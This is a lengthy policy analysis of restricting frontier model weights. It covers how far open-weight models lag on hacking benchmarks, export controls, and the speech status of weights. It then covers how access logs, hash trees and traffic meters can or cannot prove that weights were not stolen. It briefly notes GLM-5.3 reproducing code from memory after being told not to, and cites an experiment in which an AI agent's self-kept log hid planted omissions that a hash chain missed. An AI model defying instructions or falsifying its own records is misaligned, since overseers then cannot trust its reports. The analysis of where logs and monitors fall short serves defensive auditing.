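CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of many models on many tasks. It can then look for an earlier American model with the same ability as the new open one. The lag is the time between their releases.

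CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. The tests covered five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate seems more reliable because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and used some that were not public. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of completing a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

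GLM-5.2 was closer. CAISI matched its overall ability to GPT-5.2, which is about six months older, and its hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

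UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published joint results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 but did not publish an estimate of its lag in months. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the leading models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5. But Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

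GLM-5.3 followed in August. NIST, which houses CAISI, called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag, using an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI.

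The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested two of these models. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, shows how much the answer depends on the length of the task.

| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | About 5 months |
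| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking (CAISI) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Front-end coding (Axios) | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking (NIST, in The Straits Times) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

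The scores could be too high or too low. ExploitBench is public, so a model may have been trained on some of its material. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which could make a model seem more capable than it is. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is especially uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

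Average scores can also understate the danger from a model that someone can run as often as they like. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. The developer of a closed model might notice 22 attempts to break into a network, but nobody is monitoring a private copy. The simulated network had no defenders, however, and a real one may.

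### What a lag of N months buys

If an open-weight model matches a restricted one after N months, the restriction has delayed wider access to those abilities by about N months. After that, the restriction keeps them only from people who can't download and run a large model.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai launched the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". By that measure, the gap between the two was a little under five months. In June, Anthropic had expected many other developers to reach Mythos Preview's level within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3, the first open model to reach it, did so less than three months after that forecast.

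Barry's estimate suggests the opposite. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release is January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. If Barry counted from the release date, GLM-5.3 had not caught up, and the restriction was still providing extra time in September. NIST's estimate of four months goes back to about late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both already in use. The estimates differ by only two or three months, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the restriction still served its purpose.

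No one knows N on the day a restriction begins, either. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. Expecting a steady lag assumes fairly steady progress, and AISI warned that these measurements did not show whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

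If an intelligence service steals Heron's weights in month two, it has the model from then on, while everyone else still waits N months. Leaked training methods shorten N, because they help an open developer train an equally good model sooner. Restricting a model may lengthen N, because rivals can't query the model to distill it.

A short lag also reduces how much time a thief can gain. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a particular thief has a 5% chance of stealing Heron at the end of each month. If an open model will match Heron after five months, the thief waits about 4.5 months on average to get one or the other, so the chance of theft shortens the wait by only half a month. If the match will take two years, the average wait is about 14 months, nearly ten months shorter than it would be without theft. Expensive protection against theft is therefore worth more for a model that nobody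 else will match soon.

Whether N months are useful depends on what defenders do with them. The Project Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A browser maker can send a fix to most of its users within days, but a hospital may need months to update its equipment. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous models, similarly says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

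The developer can also keep outsiders about N months behind for as long as it restricts each new model. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 attack scenarios and GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13, though the scenarios were not identical.

N has to be measured for the ability that justified the restriction. For front-end coding, it was zero in July. Mathematics benchmarks don't help much, because GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored 95% or more on all three that CAISI used, which mostly shows that the tests were too easy. For general ability, Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026. None of these figures applies to biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. A government that restricts a model for its biological abilities therefore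 can't assume that open-weight models will take four months, or seven, to match them.

### Chips, hosting and the decision to publish

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work elsewhere, at the right chokepoints.

Chips are the most obvious one, because controls on them could lengthen N. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases for lack of advanced chips, and that limits on chips and distillation together could widen the lag to nine months. If so, a restriction that would have been effective for five months would be effective for nine. That is a forecast, and other evidence suggests the gap is narrowing. The Business Times'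 *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Chinese models trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench benchmark after a DeepSeek release in September, down from 15% earlier in the year. But that comparison came before the November rule on rented chips, and a 3% difference in scores could represent a few weeks of progress or many months.

Officials could also put conditions on hosting. In 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The administration also considered using the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to block unlicensed American access to the models. These measures might protect American customers from an insecure model, but they would do much less to stop a foreign hacker, who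 can run the same model on a server in another country.

The last chance to apply a tier to the weights themselves is just before publication. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and scheduled the weights for 27 July. The British and American testers published their results on 23 July, which left four days for a government to ask for a delay, but neither the British nor the American government had authority over Moonshot.

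### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment may limit how the US government uses its authority over American developers. Several groups told NTIA that publishing weights is protected speech. The Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, argued that weights communicate information to a computer, as a program's object code does. Others cited court decisions that treat source code as expression.

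The best-known precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*, in which a cryptographer challenged a rule requiring an export licence to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The court later withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rule before they did, which weakens the case as a precedent. *Bernstein* also concerned source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read, whereas nobody reads a model's weights. Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights.

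Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This seems sensible, since a court could otherwise strike down the whole system when the government needed it. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. They generally look for clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt review by a judge, so a classified threshold inside an unpublished framework would be a poor starting point for a licensing system.

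### Whether restriction makes people safer

Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative may push people towards informal channels and providers that are harder to audit. Countries that can't afford to train their own models would also depend more on foreign companies. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

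The point about dependence is persuasive, but the evidence on displacement is weaker because it concerns chips and office software, not restrictions on publishing weights. An open model on a private computer is also about the hardest kind to audit, so keeping it available does not by itself make its use more visible. Gomes proposes building checks into the hardware, but these would have to reach the chips that people already own.

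Open models can help defenders who aren't on any list of trusted partners. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos calls that claim overstated. One case can't settle the disagreement, but it does show a drawback of restriction that a count of months leaves out, because a company under attack may need a capable model that day.

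### The framework after August

The August framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they have been released, according to Axios. That leaves some room for earlier review, because every open-weight model is closed until its developer publishes it. An American company could still show officials a model before then. But the framework depends on companies wanting the administration's goodwill, so Chinese developers have little reason to take part.

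Officials told industry executives on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. It is unclear whether they have since done so. Because the framework is unpublished, they could change its scope without announcing it.

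## What a developer's access logs can and cannot prove

When a government restricts a closed-weight model, the developer usually has the only records of who has had access to it. Suppose the developer of Heron, the dangerous model in the earlier examples, says that only permitted people had access between 1 January and 31 March, and offers its access logs as proof. Heron's weights are a one-terabyte file in one data centre. Twelve engineers are permitted to read the file, and 200 organisations are permitted to use the model through the developer's service.

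The claim is too vague to check as it stands. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that anyone making such a claim should settle four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records to be used as evidence and who writes them, and the rule for judging the claim. Zhao's examples concern AI agents, such as a firm's promise that a person approves every email its agent sends, but the method also works for weights. Heron's developer would have to name the version of the access list that applied and say whether an engineer who queries the model through an internal tool has had "access".

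Zhao's rule allows three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if even one person who wasn't on the list is confirmed to have had access. It is supported only if the evidence shows that the records captured every access and that the list permitted each one. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record.

### Six kinds of record

The account of ASL-3 security that Anthropic published in May 2025 gives some idea of what a real developer might record. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Each approved request should therefore leave two names, a reason and a time. If Heron's developer works in a similar way, it could hold at least these six records:

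| Record | What an entry contains | What it can help to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage reads | The account or server that opened the weights file, and when | Whether an unlisted account read the file | Who was using the account; reads of a forgotten copy |
| Key use | Each release of the key that decrypts the weights | Whether any machine unlocked the weights without approval | What that machine did afterwards |
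| Administrator actions | Changes to permissions, software and logging | Whether somebody widened access or paused a log | Changes by a person who controls this record |
| Outbound traffic | The amount of data leaving by each route | Whether a file this large could have left | Use of the model inside the company |
| Building entry | A badge, a door and a time | Who could have touched the machines | Remote access; borrowed badges |
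| Customer sessions | An account, its requests and the answers | Whether an unlisted account used the service | Who was typing |

The records are most useful in combination. Suppose the storage system logged 412 reads of the weights during the quarter, and 411 match both an approved request and a release of the key. The remaining read may disprove the developer's claim. But if a system failure destroyed the company's approval records for that hour, the read may have been approved, and the verdict on it must be "undecidable", though losing the records is itself a failing.

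If all 412 reads match, the auditor still has to ask whether somebody altered the log, and whether there was a 413th read.

### Making changes to a log visible

A log is tamper-evident if an auditor can detect later changes to it. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one log entry or a terabyte of weights. Changing a single character of the input produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

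In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If an administrator rewrites an entry in a hash-chained log, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the edit, the administrator must recalculate every later hash. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for such a log, acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage can do this. The most recent hash therefore has to be kept somewhere the administrator can't reach.

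Chains are also inefficient to check, because an auditor who wants to confirm one entry has to recalculate every link after it. In a log of 80 million entries, confirming a randomly chosen entry takes about 800 megabytes of data, according to Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their hash-tree alternative needs three kilobytes.

To build a hash tree from eight entries, the software hashes each entry. It hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two to get a single hash called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the developer supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and checks that the final hash equals the root.

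The proof needs about log₂ N hashes for a log with N entries, so doubling the length of the log adds only one hash. A log with a billion entries needs a proof of about 30 hashes, which is about 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

Finally, the developer lodges the root with an outsider, for example by sending it to a regulator every hour. The regulator learns nothing about the entries from the 32-byte root. But if somebody later rewrites the line from 14 February, the developer can no longer produce a log that matches the root the regulator holds. The developer can also prove that today's log contains everything yesterday's did, in the same order. That proof needs at most about 90 hashes for a billion entries, according to the formula in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), which explains the design used for the web's public security certificates.

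These safeguards work only if someone audits the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that the company running the log can change an entry undetected if it knows nobody will audit that entry. The company could also show one version of the log to a regulator and another to a customer, so auditors need to compare the root hashes they have received.

Tamper-evident logs need little computing power. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, fast enough to process a billion entries in less than a week. Even so, such logs are uncommon in at least one related field. *Auditable Agents* (2026) surveyed ways of recording what AI agents do and found only two with any such protection.

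### Events that never reach the log

Suppose engineers read Heron's weights 412 times in a quarter, always with permission, and the log has 412 entries. If an intruder had also read the weights through a system that wasn't connected to the log, the log would contain the same 412 entries, with the same hashes and the same root. An auditor who has only the log can't tell whether the intrusion happened.

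Zhao proves a general version of this. If a forbidden action could have taken place without changing any record outside the audited party's control, no reliable rule can find the claim supported. Signatures, chains and roots held by outsiders don't help, because they protect only the entries that the audited party chose to submit. They can show that nobody altered those entries, which auditors call integrity, but not that none are missing, which auditors call completeness.

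Designers of tamper-evident logs often acknowledge that these logs do not prove that every event was recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists completeness as a non-goal. In *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy tool for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, the function that verifies the hash chain accepts an empty log. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an AI agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

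A developer's logs can omit whole systems without breaking a hash tree. An internal flag switched off logging on Anthropic's feedback platforms until April 2026, which would have left any hash tree intact but with fewer entries. Anthropic later wrote, according to The Next Web, that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A company is unlikely to check the logging on a system it hasn't recognised as a way in. According to the August risk report on ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic's later review of stored records still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

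The usual remedy is to have someone else keep a second record at a point that every access must pass through. For Heron, that point could be the server that releases the decryption key. If the weights are useless without the key and a separate team runs the server, that team's record should include any machine that unlocked the weights. But this only works for copies that the developer encrypted. The forgotten copy that the engineer left on a test server in the earlier example would appear in neither record. A single release of the key may also cover weeks of running the model, and an insider could send the model any number of requests in that time.

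### What outbound traffic can rule out

A large file takes time to leave a building, so the record of outbound traffic can support a negative claim in a way that the others can't. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time it takes to send:

| Speed of the connection | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a quarter of that |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
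| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |

At the highest speed, the transfer could finish before anyone had read the first alert, while the lowest speed would give defenders three months to notice it. The lowest speed is about what the six-month test in the 2025 export rule implied for a two-terabyte file.

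Besides capping how fast data can leave, a developer can meter how much does. If the meter shows that 400 gigabytes left Heron's data centre during the quarter, nobody sent the whole terabyte out over the network in that time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The auditor can conclude this without knowing who any thief was, which account they used or how they got in.

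The argument assumes that the meter covers every route out, including links to backup sites and any disks that people carry through the door. The building-entry record helps with the disks. The argument also assumes that the file can't shrink much. If somebody could reduce Heron to a quarter of its size and still have a useful model, 400 gigabytes would be more than enough to hold it. Rinberg and colleagues say that weights are generally harder to compress than text, but they also cite research into more compressible forms. A cautious auditor would compare the meter reading with the smallest version of the model worth stealing.

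A busy service makes the check harder because customers' answers leave by the same route. If Heron generated ten billion tokens a day, at roughly 17 bits each, its answers would come to about 1.9 terabytes over the quarter, and the total would be too large to rule out theft. But Rinberg and colleagues compressed AI chat transcripts to about a tenth of their size, using a small language model adapted to each conversation's topic. That would shrink Heron's answers to around 190 gigabytes, less than even the quarter-sized copy.

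They also tested a far stricter limit, in which a strong model could send only ten yes-or-no answers to a weaker model that dealt with the user. On easier tests, the weaker model then solved 23% to 72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved before, although some of the gain came from getting another try. On harder tests, it solved 7% to 38%. Few customers would pay Heron's price for that, so the compressed service seems more realistic.

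In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound traffic "preliminary". It expected they would eventually be low enough that even an attacker with deep access to its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a similar limit to stop groups of chips from training a model together while still letting them answer users in text. They think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

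Even a perfect meter would barely register a contractor who used Heron inside the company for a month, or an impostor with a customer account.

### What a quiet log is worth

Suppose all six records look clean. How reassuring that is depends on how many thefts the logs would have caught.

Take some purely illustrative numbers. Before anyone looks at the logs, there is a 5% chance that somebody stole Heron's weights during the quarter. The logs would catch 60% of thefts and never raise a false alarm. In 1,000 such quarters, there would be 50 thefts, and the logs would reveal 30 of them. That leaves 970 quiet quarters, 20 of which conceal a theft, so the chance of theft falls from 5% to about 2%. If the logs would catch only 20% of thefts, there would be 990 quiet quarters with 40 hidden thefts, and the chance would fall only to about 4%. In general, with a prior chance *p* and a detection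 rate *d*:

chance of theft after a quiet quarter = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Some thieves are also more likely to be caught than others, which a single detection rate doesn't show. For example, the 5% chance of theft might be split evenly between criminals, whom the logs would catch 90% of the time, and a foreign intelligence service, which they would catch 10% of the time. After a quiet quarter, the overall chance of theft would fall to about 2.6%, and the intelligence service would account for nine-tenths of that. The logs would have mostly ruled out criminals, who are the lesser concern for a national security tier.

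No AI developer has published its detection rate. A developer could estimate its own by hiring people to steal a decoy file several times, as in the test of RAND's SL3 described earlier, and counting how many of the thefts its staff noticed. A result of three out of five would be a rough estimate and would apply only to attackers like those hired, but it would give an outsider some basis for interpreting a log that shows no sign of theft.

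In a September threat report covering cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos". Without a detection rate, it is hard to know how much weight to give this. The statement also covers only malicious use, so it is consistent with contractors having gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview that April and reportedly built websites with it.

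### How long intruders go unnoticed

There are no good statistics on thefts of weights, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary break-ins. *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone found out, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities and so start with an employee's access.

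A cap on outbound transfer speed gives defenders time, but they need another way to notice the intruder before the copying is finished. At 1 megabit a second, a thief needs 93 days to copy a terabyte, about a month less than the median espionage case went unnoticed. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy malware, intruders stayed for an average of 393 days, long enough to send out more than four terabytes at that speed.

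Finding no intrusion in the first quarter's logs is weaker evidence that none occurred on 1 April than it would be a year later. At the median detection time in these statistics, even an espionage case that began on 1 January would not be discovered until early May. A developer that certifies its logs every quarter should therefore recheck its earlier certificates.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%, often to demand a ransom. Somebody who has stolen weights for a government has no reason to announce it. Excluding the cases that attackers announced, victims found the intrusion first about 60% of the time (52 ÷ 86). That happens to match the higher detection rate in the example above, but the true rate is probably lower, because Mandiant can't count intrusions that nobody has discovered. A leading AI developer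 may well be better at detecting intrusions than the average victim, but it also attracts better attackers.

If a developer finds an intruder late, the relevant records may be gone. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so if an intruder has been inside for 393 days, the logs for the first 303 are missing, including the day they got in. Mandiant also found intruders clearing system logs to hide what they had taken. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that espionage groups favour network devices that can't run ordinary security software and store very little, so investigators may have few traces to examine.

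Mandiant advises companies to keep logs for much longer, send them to a central store immediately, and raise an alarm if a log stops unexpectedly. The alarm would help reveal missing entries, because a gap is a reason to investigate even if every surviving entry passes verification.

### Administrators who control the logs

The people who run the systems that record access are best placed to hide it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to two standard US government controls against this. One divides conflicting duties between different people, and the other protects audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion. At Heron's developer, nobody who can grant access to the weights should also be able to edit the record of who used that access.

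Hash trees protect only the entries logged before an administrator turns dishonest or an intruder takes over the logging machine. If that happens at noon and the regulator received a root hash at 11:59, nobody can change the morning's entries without detection. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a system that also lets an auditor identify which entries come from before the tampering. Sending root hashes more often protects more of the earlier entries, but from noon onwards the administrator or intruder still decides what the machine records.

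Anthropic's security standard leaves a gap here because it excludes "sophisticated" insiders. In May 2025, a footnote in the policy defined them as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. That definition would cover all 12 engineers permitted to read Heron's weights and the administrators who look after those systems, so the developer could meet the standard without claiming that it would catch any of them.

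Separating duties also works only against individuals. In Zhao's model, a record counts as independent if another team in the same firm writes it. That is reasonable if the worry is one dishonest engineer, but much less so if the company would rather hide a theft, because both teams answer to the same management. A government would then need a record kept by someone outside the company, or perhaps hardware attestation.

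### Accounts that several people use

A log entry for a request to Heron can be authentic, complete and accurate but still mislead readers about who made it. The person typing may have been the customer's contractor, a stranger with a stolen key, or someone who bought access from a reseller.

In an example from Zhao, a company's mail system shows that four emails with attachments left an AI agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Until another record identifies the sender, the auditor can't tell whether the agent broke the rules.

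The developer's logs can reveal careless sharing. If one account is active in Toronto and Singapore in the same minute, the developer has reason to call the customer. If the customer admits to lending its password, that single case disproves a claim that no passwords were shared that quarter. Ordinary-looking traffic doesn't prove that no sharing took place.

The customer could supply the second record. Suppose Heron's developer counts 9,000 requests from a hospital in March, and the hospital's own system, where each employee logs in separately, accounts for only 8,400, leaving 600 unexplained. This comparison would be easy to automate and would reveal much more than the developer's log alone, but every customer would have to keep such records and share the totals. A government could make that a condition of access for 200 organisations, but it would be impractical for millions of users.

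### Reasons not to look

Some of the evidence is missing because customers don't want it kept. In 2025 Anthropic described its monitoring as "subject to retention and privacy constraints". Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for these models overrides contracts in which it had agreed to keep nothing. Customers who use the models can't opt out. Anthropic says it logs every time an employee looks at the data.

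Thirty days is a long time to keep a law firm's confidential documents, but it is much shorter than 122 days. If Heron's developer followed the same rule and learned in July that an impostor had held an account in March, it might still have the payment details but not the conversations. Crosby and Wallach's hash tree could ease this conflict between confidentiality and keeping evidence a little, by letting a company delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. An auditor could then at least tell routine deletion from a cover-up.

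The law can also give developers a reason not to investigate. If a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice finds an odd entry in its storage log, it can investigate, which may start the five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights, or it can decide that the entry is probably a software fault. Most security staff would presumably investigate, but their managers may be less keen in the month before a large funding round. A written finding could also become evidence in a lawsuit.

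The developer pays the whole cost of looking for a theft, but if an intelligence service uses Heron against a power grid, most of the harm falls on other people. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts and officials, recommends public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially. Long-term storage of detailed logs, and staff to read them, would seem to qualify.

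Developers have at least one commercial reason to keep good logs. Mandiant warns that a company unable to show what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so. A developer with complete records might be able to say that the intruder reached two laptops and never touched the weights, but only after somebody has found the intruder.

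## Outside checks: assessors, hardware proof and compelled records

Most of what outsiders know about the security of model weights comes from the developers, and little public evidence shows how accurate their accounts are. The US military has a longer record with the same problem, since its suppliers have scored their own security for years and auditors have checked some of them.

### A score of 104 and a score of −142

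Many military suppliers hold controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings, which isn't secret but which the government wants protected. Their contracts require them to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. Some of these requirements, including multifactor login and records of what users do, also appear on RAND's lists for model weights.

In a presentation to contractors, DIBCAC (2020), the Pentagon's assessment centre, described three levels of confidence in a supplier's score. The lowest comes from the supplier's self-assessment. For the middle level, government staff review the supplier's documents, and for the highest they also watch it demonstrate its security measures.

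Between 2018 and 2023, the Pentagon's inspector general published five audits covering 29 contractors. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), all five found that contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors met cybersecurity requirements. Four found that contractors did not enforce multifactor login or strong passwords. Three found that contractors did not produce and review reports of system and user activity, so they might not have been able to tell an outside assessor who had opened a file.

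These audits can't show how common the failings were across the industry. For the 2019 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General chose the contractors it examined without statistical sampling, and 29 companies are a tiny share of the military's suppliers.

The clearest example is MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. Scores can be negative because each missing requirement lowers the score by nearly three points on average. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that MORSECORP had implemented only 22% of the requirements. The company corrected its score in June 2023, 11 months after hearing from the consultant and three months after receiving a government subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case, according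 to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

The two scores are 18 months apart, so the true figure in January 2021 may not have been −142. But MORSECORP admitted that it never fully implemented the requirements between January 2018 and February 2023, and that until January 2021 it lacked a proper written security plan for its systems.

The case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment. The whistleblower received $851,000 of the settlement. Foley & Lardner (2025), another law firm, notes that the settlement does not indicate that anyone had breached the company's systems.

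A second company settled similar allegations this November. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes claims that ILC Dover and a related company were missing some controls and had inaccurate assessments between 2018 and 2024. The government again did not allege a specific breach.

AI developers may not misreport their security on this scale, since they employ stronger security teams than a typical parts supplier and would lose far more from a theft. But the Pentagon's scores were specific enough to check, so a consultant could show that a score of 104 was wrong. Most developers' safety frameworks instead make promises such as "strong access controls", which are too vague to disprove.

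### The Pentagon's retreat from outside assessment

The Pentagon designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to replace much of this self-scoring. The second of its three levels covers all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. The first phase began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. A second phase would have made much more use of private assessors from 10 November 2026.

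On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War, suspended the second phase of CMMC. In the announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), officials blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said the programme was driving innovative companies away. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that officials writing new contracts may now require only self-assessments. Contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements, and the government will still do some assessments itself.

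At a congressional hearing on 18 November, the head of a five-person company complained that it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

There were also too few assessors. About 80,000 contractors needed second-level certification (Smith, *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*, 2026), and by May there were 103 authorised assessment firms (Host, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, 2026). If each contractor needed an assessment every three years, each firm would have had to complete about 260 a year, or roughly one every working day.

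The assessors also needed checking. Shaw, a lawyer writing about a 2025 inspector general audit, says the Pentagon did not effectively ensure that assessment firms met all the eligibility requirements before authorising them. An unqualified assessor may be worse than none, because officials stop checking once they have the certificate.

Contractors are mostly scoring themselves again for now, but the Pentagon has not said it will abandon outside assessment. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in September that the programme should depend less on assessments made at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

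Neither practical problem should stop a government from assessing AI developers. Only a dozen or so companies make the most capable models, and any of them could easily pay $200,000. The organisations that use restricted models are more like the Pentagon's suppliers, because there are many of them and some may be small. Anthropic had about 200 partners for Claude Mythos Preview by June, and a small water company among them might find a full assessment as hard to afford as the five-person contractor did. It would probably be better to assess the developers thoroughly and hold partners to a short list of requirements about accounts and passwords.

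### Four kinds of outside checker

To check the claims of Heron's developer, a government could send auditors, a public research centre, a team of hired attackers or its own resident staff, and each would find different things.

| Checker | What it could establish | What it could miss | Likely cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors with internal access | Whether promised measures exist and separate records agree | Access that no system recorded | Small for a leading developer | Firms sell audits, but the field lacks agreed protocols |
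| Federally funded research centre | The same, with help from classified intelligence | The same | Public money and some delay | The centres exist, but would need a new assignment |
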